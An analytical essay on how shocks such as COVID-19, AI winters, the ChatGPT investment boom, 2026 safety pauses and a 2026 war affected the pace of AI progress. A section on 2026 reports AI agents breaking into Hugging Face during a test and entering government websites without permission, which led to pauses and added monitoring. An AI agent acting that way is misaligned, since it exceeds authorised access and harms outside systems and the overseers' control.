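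Inventors also responded to the pandemic. Bloom, Davis and Zhestkova (2021), in *COVID-19 Shifted Patent Applications*, found that the share of American patent applications containing terms such as "video conferencing" and "telework" more than doubled between January and September 2020. Chicago Booth, a business school, reports from the same research that the share was 0.53% in January, 0.74% in February and 1.07% in July.

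At that point the surge could have come from companies rushing to file inventions that were nearly finished. In that case the share would have dropped back once they had filed them, which is a test that only time could provide. Davis and colleagues repeated the search on 5.6 million applications, covering filings up to July 2025, with a slightly longer list of 49 terms. The share was 0.42% in 2019 and 0.72% in 2023, and it was still about 50% above its earlier level in mid-2025. (They also dropped an adjustment for publication delays, so these levels are not directly comparable with the 2020 figures.)

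The larger share of patent applications that mention technologies such as video calls is the best evidence that the pandemic had a lasting effect on the direction of innovation in digital technology. The total number of applications rose after the pandemic, so the larger share does not come from a fall in other inventions. Almost all of the increase came from companies, with no clear increase at universities, which fits the theory that firms direct research towards growing markets. Lawyers may have started to mention video calls in applications for inventions that had little to do with them, which would raise the count without any change in research. But the share also rose when Davis and colleagues searched only titles, where a passing mention is unlikely.

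The shift was small relative to all invention, about three extra applications in every thousand. Some of it involved AI. Among speech recognition patents, the share mentioning remote work rose from 4.6% before the pandemic to 8.3% afterwards. But this does not mean that speech recognition improved faster, since inventors may only have redirected the same amount of work from, for example, dictation to video meetings.

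The evidence is weaker for automation software. IBM found that 61% of companies were already using some kind of automation software in 2021, from tools that monitor computer networks to programs that copy data between forms, and another 19% planned to within a year. IBM said that the pandemic had accelerated this use. More than a third of respondents said that the need to make employees more productive during the pandemic had influenced their decision to use automation, which is again a report of motives. An acceleration would be consistent with Hershbein and Kahn's finding that employers in hard-hit areas bought more computers after the 2008 crisis.

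Firms had good reason to choose simpler tools first. Vanian reports that companies were more likely to spend on urgent needs, such as video-conferencing software, than on AI that might take years to pay off. Brynjolfsson attributed the delay to the changes in working methods that AI required, and estimated that redesigning processes and retraining staff could cost up to ten times as much as the technology itself. A firm that sent its staff home in March 2020 could set up video calls within days, whereas rebuilding a warehouse or a claims department around AI would have taken money and management time when both were scarce. Some of the simpler products did include AI, such as software that removed background noise from calls, but few managers would have counted this as adopting AI.

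## AI research during COVID-19

Universities across Europe and North America closed their buildings in March 2020. AI researchers could keep working more easily than most scientists because they could run many of their experiments on remote computers from home. Early counts of papers and conference attendance suggested that they were getting more done than usual.

### Conferences and papers

Attendance at nine AI conferences almost doubled in 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021). Every major conference that year except one in February met online, so people could attend without paying for flights or waiting for visas. Online attendance was also hard to count. A robotics conference kept its talks open for three months, which inflated its total. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) puts attendance at 16 conferences in 2021 at about 88,000,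 but a third of that total came from a single machine learning conference that counted session visitors instead of attendees. Attendance returned to its pre-pandemic level in 2022, probably because conferences were meeting in person again, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The surge therefore reflects easier access to conferences more than an increase in research.

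Paper counts are uncertain evidence of how the pandemic affected AI research. The number of AI journal papers grew by 34.5% in 2020, compared with 19.6% in 2019, but journals can take a year to publish a paper, so many of the 2020 papers describe work from 2019. Microsoft closed the database behind these figures at the end of 2021, and Stanford HAI has since recounted AI papers several times, with very different results.

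The 2022 edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* counted 162,444 AI papers worldwide in 2010, while the 2024 edition counted about 88,000 for that year. Counts of conference papers differ even more. The 2022 edition found about 72,000 in 2021, 19.4% below the 2019 peak, while the 2024 edition found only 22,727 in 2020, followed by a marked rise over the next two years. The 2025 edition switched databases again and counted only computer science papers. With revisions this large, a one-year jump in journal papers is weak evidence of a change in 2020.

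Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, appear much sooner after the work than peer-reviewed papers do. AI researchers posted 5,478 papers on arXiv, the field's main preprint server, in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020, an average growth of about 45% a year. According to the 2021 index, the fastest-growing of the seven subject categories in this total grew by no more than 36% in 2020. Total growth that year was therefore at most about 36%, which is still fast but below the average of at least 47% over the four years before the pandemic. Growing fields tend to slow down in this way, so the pandemic may not be the reason.

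Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rose from about 4,900 in 2018 to 6,700 in 2019 and 9,500 in 2020. The 2020 deadline was in June, so much of that work began before the lockdowns. Submissions fell slightly to about 9,100 in 2021, when most came from projects started during the pandemic, and rose to about 10,400 in 2022. NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets in 2021, which took some papers out of the main count, but that probably doesn't explain the whole change from 40% growth to a small decline.

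Figures for language research are similar. According to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, together published 1,128 papers in 2019, 1,323 in 2020, 1,425 in 2021 and 1,432 in 2022, so growth slowed from 40% in 2019 to almost nothing in 2022. ACL's paper count then grew by half in 2023. Here too the organisers changed the rules during these years, when they began publishing some accepted papers in a separate volume.

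*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, and *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023) found that the number of AI papers rose consistently from 2013 to 2022. But the yearly data offer no good evidence that the pandemic made AI researchers more productive. If anything, they suggest a mild slowdown one or two years later.

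### Working time and new projects

Surveys of scientists help explain why a slowdown might come late. In April 2020, Myers, Tham and colleagues surveyed 4,535 heads of research groups at universities and other non-profit institutions in the United States and Europe for *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020). Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54, and the time they spent on research had fallen by 24%.

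Computer scientists lost less research time than laboratory scientists. Research time fell by 30 to 40% in fields such as biochemistry and chemistry, which rely on lab benches and living samples. Computer science, mathematics, statistics and economics had the smallest declines. Myers and colleagues report that declines differed by as much as fourfold between fields, so the least affected fields probably lost around 10%.

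Home life affected research time more than field did. Research time fell by about 16 percentage points more for respondents with a child under five, after controlling for field and other characteristics. The average change varied by about 7 points between fields, while individual changes within the same field varied by about 50. Some computer scientists with toddlers therefore lost much more research time than some chemists without them. About a fifth of all respondents spent more time on research than before.

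The survey is imperfect evidence about AI research. Only about 1.6% of the scientists who received the email responded, and people with unusually good or bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Myers and colleagues also left out students and company employees, who do much of the research in AI.

Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of New Ideas*, repeated the survey with 6,982 scientists and found that by January 2021 working time had recovered to 4% below its pre-pandemic level. But 27% of respondents had started no new project in 2020, compared with 9% in 2019. Scientists who did no research on COVID-19, about two-thirds of the sample, published 9% fewer papers and started 36% fewer projects. A typical scientist starts about three projects a year, so the 36% drop amounts to about one fewer project each.

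The loss of new projects, unlike the loss of working time, was about the same in nearly every field, including those that need no laboratory. Only biochemists did clearly worse than average. Gao and colleagues suspect the cause was fewer chance conversations and more fatigue and anxiety. Publication records offer some support for this. On papers unrelated to COVID-19, the share of author pairs working together for the first time fell by about 5% in 2020, and the drop was larger for preprints from the second half of the year than for those from the first. Saloon closures had a similar effect on American inventors before Prohibition.

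Computer scientists may have kept most of their working hours while their new ideas declined as much as everyone else's. The paper counts fit this, since researchers could finish and submit existing work in 2020 and would have had less to submit in 2021. The evidence is only suggestive, because "new project" means different things in different fields, and Gao and colleagues did not report separate results for AI.

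The lost research effort probably slowed overall progress only slightly. By the rough conversion from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, halving research effort for a year would set progress back by about three months. By the same conversion, losing 10% of research time for a year would set it back two or three weeks. If 36% fewer new projects meant 36% less effort, the setback would be about two months.

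### Diagnosing COVID-19 with AI

Coronavirus tests were scarce in early 2020, and many AI researchers thought they could help by training neural networks to recognise the disease in chest X-rays and CT scans. This work was quick to start because the networks already existed, hospitals were posting images online, and a student with one graphics card could train a classifier in a day.

*Understanding the temporal evolution of COVID-19 research through machine learning* (Ebadi, Xi and colleagues, 2020) analysed 14,172 papers on the disease from January to May 2020. Papers in the medical database PubMed covered a wide range of problems, while those on arXiv concentrated on systems to predict or diagnose the disease. The number on arXiv dipped slightly in May, when the number in PubMed was still rising steeply. One month is too short to establish a trend, but the dip may mean that computational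 work on the disease peaked early.

Very few of the prediction models published for COVID-19 were usable. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed them in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020) and updated the review several times. For one update, they screened more than 37,000 titles and assessed 232 models, some based on machine learning and others on ordinary statistics. They judged nearly all to be at high risk of bias, meaning the models would probably perform worse on real patients than reported. They recommended none for clinical use but thought two were promising enough for further testing. In the last update, in 2022, they assessed 606 models for predicting who would catch the disease or how ill patients would become, and rated 29 at low risk of bias.

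*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) covers only machine learning on chest images. The researchers searched papers from January to early October 2020 and identified 2,212 candidates. They kept 415 after an initial screening, and 62 of these passed a check on whether the methods were sound and well documented. They found none of the 62 fit for clinical use.

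The most common problem was in the data. Developers combined public image collections without knowing where each picture came from, so the same scan could appear in both the training and test sets. Some used X-rays of children aged one to five as examples without COVID-19, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A network could score well on such data by telling children from adults. Many developers also never tested their model on patients from another hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) did this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and found that accuracy fell sharply. They also found that the networks relied partly on features such as the text markers that radiographers put on images.

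Most of these mistakes were well known before 2020, but haste, the lack of doctors on some teams and the wish to publish while the subject was urgent made them more likely. A large, carefully collected dataset proved more useful than a sophisticated network. The two models that Wynants and colleagues singled out were fairly simple. One, a British score for predicting deaths in hospital, used eight routine measurements, such as age and oxygen level, and its developers had data on more than 35,000 patients.

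AI did help identify a treatment. In February 2020 Richardson, Griffin and colleagues at the company BenevolentAI and Imperial College London searched for approved drugs that might help, using a method and a database of medical relationships that the firm had developed before the pandemic. They proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, in a short *Lancet* article. American regulators authorised it for emergency use in November 2020, and clinical trials showed that it reduced deaths among patients in hospital with COVID-19.

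AI made up a small part of COVID-19 research. Scientists published more than 100,000 papers on the disease in 2020, about 4% of the world's research output. The 2,212 candidate papers that Roberts and colleagues found by early October were only a few per cent of the COVID-19 total, and some did not use AI at all. Their count leaves out other uses of AI, such as forecasting case numbers, so the true share was somewhat higher. Doctors and medical physicists wrote many of the candidates, which equal only about 6% of the number of AI preprints on arXiv that year. The pandemic therefore changed what some researchers worked on but took few people away from general AI research. Private investment changed more, shifting heavily towards drug discovery in 2020.

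### GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

Two of the most important AI results of the decade appeared in the first year of the pandemic. OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, eleven weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a text. It could translate, answer questions or write simple code when given a few examples in its instructions. It had 175 billion parameters, or adjustable values, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor.

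OpenAI made nearly all the decisions behind GPT-3 before the pandemic. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July and agreed to build computers for it. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed that language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text from 2019 or earlier.

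AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, a problem that biologists had worked on for 50 years. DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, then compare the predictions with the measurements. On 30 November 2020 the organisers announced that AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. A score of about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment. On the hardest proteins it scored 87, up from just under 60 for the first AlphaFold, which won the contest in December 2018.

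DeepMind redesigned the system after the 2018 contest, and the team was working towards the next one long before the lockdowns. The pandemic did affect how DeepMind used the system. In March 2020 the company published predicted shapes for several coronavirus proteins.

The results of 2021 and 2022 are a better test, since researchers did most of that work during the pandemic. In January 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, and DALL·E, which draws pictures from text. That summer it published Codex, a version of GPT-3 that writes programs. In March 2022 DeepMind reported that most large language models were trained on far too little text for their size. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed a DeepMind model four times larger trained with about the same compute. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. These results show no sign of a shortage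 of ideas, but they can't show whether the pandemic kept researchers from starting other projects.

### Compute and the length of tasks

Series of measurements are more informative about the pace of AI progress than lists of famous results. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations developers used to train each notable model. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR recorded how long skilled people took to do about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's score is the length of task it can complete half the time. They found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

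The table gives approximate figures from both series for models published between 2019 and 2023.

| Model | Date | Training compute (operations) | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | Not disclosed | 36 seconds |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 minutes |

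Progress looks slower in the middle of this period. Task length doubled about every 11 months between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which left GPT-3.5 seven or eight months behind a projection from GPT-3 at METR's long-run rate. It then doubled every four months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and by March 2023 the series was about two months ahead of the projection.

Training compute follows the same pattern. For notable models, it has doubled about every five months, or grown roughly fivefold a year, according to Stanford HAI. Between GPT-3 and PaLM it grew only about threefold a year, so PaLM was about seven months behind the five-month doubling trend extended from GPT-3. GPT-4 was about three months behind the same trend.

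A pandemic delay followed by a recovery would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. GPT-3 used more than 150 times as much compute as GPT-2 had 15 months earlier, far above the usual rate, so growth would probably have slowed afterwards anyway. The record for compute used by any AI system had also stalled before the pandemic, since Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used as much compute in 2017 as GPT-3 later did. Farmer and Lafond model technological progress as a random walk, in which lost progress does not come back by itself, so the quick recovery suggests uneven release dates more than lasting damage.

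The two series are also not independent, because a model with more compute can usually complete longer tasks. Their agreement therefore adds less support than it seems to.

Changes in the pace of algorithmic progress are harder to date. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, but this is a rough average over 2012 to 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, estimated nine months for image recognition, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months. Neither estimate is precise enough to distinguish 2020 to 2022 from the years around it. Chinchilla is one sign that methods kept improving, and because of it, compute figures alone understate progress in 2022.

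### The chip shortage

The pandemic could also have slowed AI by making chips scarce. In spring 2020 carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled their chip orders. People working and studying at home then bought laptops and games consoles, and chipmakers used the freed capacity to supply them. When car sales recovered, carmakers had to wait for chips. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Japanese plant worsened the shortage in early 2021. Industry analysts estimated that it reduced production by about 10 million vehicles that year. Supplies did not return to normal for many buyers until 2023.

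The worst shortages were of cheap controller chips from older production lines, whereas AI developers need the most advanced chips. But graphics cards for home computers were also scarce. Nvidia launched its RTX 3080 card in September 2020 at $699. By May 2021 German shops were charging around three times the list price for its new cards, and prices did not return to normal until the middle of 2022. The pandemic was only partly responsible, because people were also buying cards to mine cryptocurrencies. Prices fell as cryptocurrencies lost value, and in September 2022 Ethereum, the currency most often mined with graphics cards, ended mining. The high prices probably hurt students and small university groups most, because they often work with gaming cards.

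Large companies bought more AI chips throughout the shortage. Nvidia's data centre revenue rose from $3.0 billion in the year to January 2020 to $6.7 billion, $10.6 billion and $15.0 billion in the next three years, although its purchase of Mellanox accounts for part of the first increase. Parts were still hard to get for some projects, including an AI supercomputer with 6,080 Nvidia chips that Meta announced in January 2022. Meta said that the pandemic and industry-wide shortages had affected supplies of everything from graphics chips to optical equipment. Nvidia's sales might have grown faster with unlimited supply, but such rapid growth makes it unlikely that frontier AI developers faced a severe shortage.

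Stanford HAI's figures suggest that computing power per dollar grew more slowly during the pandemic than before it. The Nvidia A100 of June 2020 offered about ten times as much computing power per dollar as the P100 of April 2016, a gain of about 75% a year. The next generation, the H100, began shipping in autumn 2022 and offered 1.7 times as much as the A100, a gain of only about 25% a year. The long-run average is about 43% a year, because the cost of a given level of performance falls by around 30% annually.

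Value for money therefore improved more slowly during the shortage. Supply problems may have contributed, but Nvidia also had few competitors and could charge more as demand grew. Comparing two pairs of chips cannot separate these causes. Any slowdown made little difference to the longer trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the cost of computing on graphics chips fell by more than 99% between 2006 and 2024, or about 29% a year.

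AI chips became much scarcer in 2023, after most buyers of other chips could get what they needed. Unlike the earlier shortage, this one came from companies rushing to buy H100s because of ChatGPT's success.

### How large an effect could go unnoticed

Only one of METR's models in the table, GPT-3.5, was released between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which came out almost three years apart. Epoch AI has compute estimates for hundreds of models, but only a handful were near the frontier in those years. A single company's choice of release date can therefore change the apparent pace of progress. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before release, which is as long as the largest shortfall in either series.

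An effect of about half a year in either direction could easily go undetected in data like these. The surveys of working time and new projects suggest a loss of two weeks to two months. At METR's long-run rate, a two-month delay would have shortened GPT-4's task length from 5 minutes to about 4, which is well within the uncertainty of the measurement. The series are therefore equally consistent with the pandemic having no effect on capability and with the modest slowdown that the surveys imply. A lasting change of a few per cent in the slope would be even harder to detect, as Farmer and Lafond's formula shows.

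The data can rule out very large effects. If the pandemic had stopped progress for two years, GPT-4 would have managed tasks of about 30 seconds, and if it had doubled the pace for two years, tasks of nearly an hour.

A larger change in the METR series came later. In January 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled about every four months since 2023, much faster than before. By February it had measured a model that could complete tasks of more than ten hours, and the strongest systems have improved further. The series includes far more models from after 2023, so this change is easier to see than any change in 2020 or 2021. It also began after the lockdowns had ended, when companies were spending much more on compute and had found better ways to train models to reason.

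Training compute for the largest AI models had passed 10²⁶ operations by early 2025, several times the estimate for GPT-4, though companies now disclose less about these models. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, 6.3% more than the year before. About 101,000 people attended the main AI conferences in 2025, more than in 2021, when the conferences were held online.

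## Shocks from inside the AI field

Events within the AI field can change its funding, staffing and compute more directly than a pandemic, economic slump or war can, because sponsors and investors are reacting to AI itself. The clearest examples are the funding cuts known as AI winters and the rush of investment after ChatGPT's release.

### The cuts of the 1970s

In the 1960s, most American money for AI came from the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA). It supported a handful of laboratories and set few conditions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received about $3 million a year.

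In late 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The amendment was one cause of the first AI winter, and it was partly a shock from outside the field. It grew out of Vietnam War politics. Students were protesting against military research on campus, and Senator Mike Mansfield, a critic of the war, wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic science.

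The amendment did little direct damage to budgets. Congress relaxed the wording a year later, and the Pentagon ended only a small share of its projects. The lasting change was that DARPA's managers increasingly wanted results the armed forces could use, so laboratories could no longer count on money to hire good people and let them choose their own problems. In 1976 DARPA declined to extend a five-year, $15 million programme on speech recognition, although a system from Carnegie Mellon University had met most of its targets. Moravec, then a student at Stanford, later put much of the blame on researchers who had promised too much.

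In Britain the cuts followed a review by the mathematician James Lighthill, which the Science Research Council published in 1973. Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the work meant to connect them, such as general-purpose robots. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems failed when the number of possibilities grew. The Council then stopped funding AI at all but a few universities. Edinburgh lost support for a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, and its AI group broke up into smaller units. Geoffrey Hinton, who had studied AI there, struggled to find research money in Britain and moved to California in 1978. Large-scale funding returned only in 1983, when the government started a £350 million computing programme, partly paid for by industry, in response to a Japanese one.

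Research continued throughout the AI winter. Researchers in Marseille and Edinburgh developed Prolog, a programming language based on logic. At Stanford, doctors and computer scientists used money from health agencies to build MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics about as well as specialists did. Projects with practical uses survived better than general ones, so the winter changed the direction of research as well as the amount.

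Chess is one of the few areas with a consistent measure of capability over this period. The best program had a rating of about 1,500 in 1967, 2,250 in 1983 and 2,550 in 1989, a gain of roughly 50 points a year both before and after 1983. But chess programs improved largely because computers got faster, and small, cheap teams built them. Work on robots or language depended much more on grants, and there is no comparable record of its progress.

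### Lisp machines and the second winter

Money returned to AI in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Many companies ran them on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Symbolics, the leading maker, sold more than $100 million worth in its best year. The market collapsed around 1987 because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run the same programs for much less. Symbolics laid off much of its staff over the next few years and went bankrupt in 1993.

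This part of the winter came from progress in general computing. Engineers lost their jobs and investors lost money, but universities could now do the same research on cheaper machines. The loss of public money probably did more harm to research. DARPA had begun a large AI programme in 1983, but in 1987 a new head of its computing office cut AI funding sharply, dismissing expert systems as clever programming. Attendance at the main American AI conference had passed 5,000 in the mid-1980s and fell to a fraction of that within a few years.

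Some of the most useful research of the period relied on other funding. At Bell Laboratories, a telephone company's research lab, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. Banks later used its successors to read cheques. Other researchers improved speech recognition with statistical methods and avoided the label "AI".

Limited compute explains the 23 years between LeCun's network and the similar one that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 better than the AI winter does. Epoch AI estimates that training the 2012 network took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A workstation of the late 1980s managed a few million a second, so it would have needed thousands of years. Better funding might have led to some of the methods earlier, but it could not have produced the 2012 result.

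Neither AI winter had a clear effect on capability, although the evidence is thin. Based on a rough conversion from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, halving AI funding for a year would delay progress by about four months. If the winters cut funding by about half for several years, they probably delayed progress by a year or two, mostly in fields with no other sponsor.

### What ChatGPT did to investment

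OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It contained little new technology, but it proved that very large numbers of people wanted to use such a system. OpenAI had finished training the underlying GPT-3.5 model early that year, and in March it had published the method that made the model follow instructions, which uses human ratings of its answers. It had also already trained GPT-4. Competitors had similar systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released.

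At first, investors mostly moved money within AI. According to Stanford HAI, private investment in generative AI rose about eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while private investment in AI as a whole fell. The larger change came from technology companies building data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022. In early 2026, they planned to spend about $650 billion that year, though not all of it on AI. Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected*, a summary of Stanford's latest AI Index, puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at its peak.

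If Nvidia's data centre revenue had kept growing at its pace from the three years to January 2023, it would have reached $75 billion in the year to January 2026. It reached about $194 billion, more than two and a half times as much. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia's profit margins also rose, so the extra money bought less extra compute than the rise in revenue implies. Some of the growth would also have come without ChatGPT, since GPT-4 was already in development.

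More companies also entered the field. Mistral in France, xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China all started in 2023, and Google merged its two AI laboratories that April. GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10²⁵ operations in training, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models. The best models also became closer in performance. Stanford HAI found that the gap between the first and tenth models in a ranking based on users' votes fell from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. Qazinform reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was 2.7% in March 2026.

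Despite all this spending, the compute used to train the largest models kept growing about fivefold a year, not clearly faster than before. If compute grows fivefold a year and its price falls by 30% a year, the cost of the largest training runs rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million in 2022, roughly what OpenAI's Sam Altman has said GPT-4 cost, would be followed three years later by one costing more than $4 billion. Few investors would have paid that for a technology without customers. ChatGPT may therefore have mattered most by keeping the old trend going, which would not show up as faster growth.

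### When progress sped up

METR's measurements of task length show faster progress after 2023, but two newer sources point to late 2025 or 2026 for the clearest acceleration. One is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure that the company uses to track pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of

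−ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Lower values are better. OpenAI calculates it on its own internal code, which the models have not seen in training.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

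The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that large gains resumed only with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came mostly from later stages of training, including teaching models to reason step by step. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, also describe gains coming increasingly from these stages. The flat stretch may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and longer tokens are harder to predict. The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned the shape of the curve.

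OpenAI attributes its steep gains in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI doing the research. This is the best evidence that the money that followed ChatGPT sped up progress at the frontier, after a delay of about three years. But it is the company's own judgement, and it doesn't separate money that ChatGPT attracted from money that would have come anyway.

METR gives a different explanation for similar gains at Anthropic. After examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks, it found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

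The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's measure covers only pretraining, while METR's covers finished models. Even if AI did most of the work, Anthropic needed a lot of compute to run it, and customers helped pay for that compute. ChatGPT could therefore have contributed to both, though neither is evidence that it was necessary.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's warnings that its index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's flat pretraining curve for the same years makes the second warning more plausible. If the earlier pace was abnormally low, part of the doubling is a return to normal. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. According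 to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

### Delays after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, without being told to. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also exceeded their instructions in other cases, for example by entering government websites without permission. Several delays followed, some affecting research and others only what the public could use.

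| Company | Period in 2026 | What it delayed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–August | Reinforcement learning for its newest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Research |
| OpenAI | September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Research |
| OpenAI | September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Release |
| Anthropic | From November | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Research |

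Slower release is the easier change to see. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", its safety chief told reporters (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). But the incidents were not the only reason for caution. In June, before the break-in, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages.

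A company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, so delaying a release need not slow progress at the frontier. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs a rival laboratory, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

Research at OpenAI slowed for a time after the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company stopped research runs that could reach the internet, then let them resume one by one. It also began monitoring far more of its models' activity, which adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause also put the company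 at a real competitive disadvantage.

Monitoring is a permanent expense, but it would probably delay progress by a fixed amount without changing its pace. If the extra 20% applied to all of a laboratory's work, a fixed budget would buy about a sixth less research. With compute doubling every six months, the laboratory would return to its earlier level of research in about seven weeks and stay about seven weeks behind its old path. The pace would change only if the share of compute spent on monitoring kept rising.

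Anthropic's case is less clear. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but METR found that the company's progress was nearly twice as fast as before during the same months. In November Amodei announced the delay to pretraining, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders can't verify the original date and that Anthropic released new products on schedule throughout. The post accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

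Even if progress stopped completely for the six weeks, the delay would be small compared with the acceleration. At 1.9 times the old speed, the halt would set the company back by about 11 weeks of progress at its old speed, while a full year of work would gain about 47 extra weeks. The actual loss should be smaller, since the company can improve existing models while it waits. Six weeks is also within the range of two weeks to two months that surveys of scientists suggest for the pandemic's effect on AI.

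If the leading laboratory pauses, the frontier stops advancing only until a competitor catches up, and Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The investment that followed ChatGPT created several competitors and strengthened others, so a pause by one laboratory probably matters less now than it would have in 2022. This is one reason Amodei and OpenAI both want limits that apply to every frontier company.

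## The 2026 war in the Middle East and the energy shock

In 2026, a war in the Middle East put pressure on the energy, chips and money that AI companies depend on. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February. Iran struck back at targets around the Gulf, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped. Before the war, the strait had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). BIS, an international bank owned by central banks, called the closure "historic".

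The war was still going on in the autumn. The International Monetary Fund's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumed that oil would average $95.74 a barrel in 2026, about 41% more than in 2025, and that the strait would not reopen until March 2027.

### Electricity

Energy prices have only a small effect on the cost of developing frontier AI, despite the size of its data centres. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*, a newsletter article from April, put energy at an estimated 2 to 6% of the cost of developing a model. Most of the rest goes on chips and staff. If the energy bill rose by half, development would cost 1 to 3% more, and a fixed budget would buy up to 3% less compute. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so a 3% loss equals about a week of growth.

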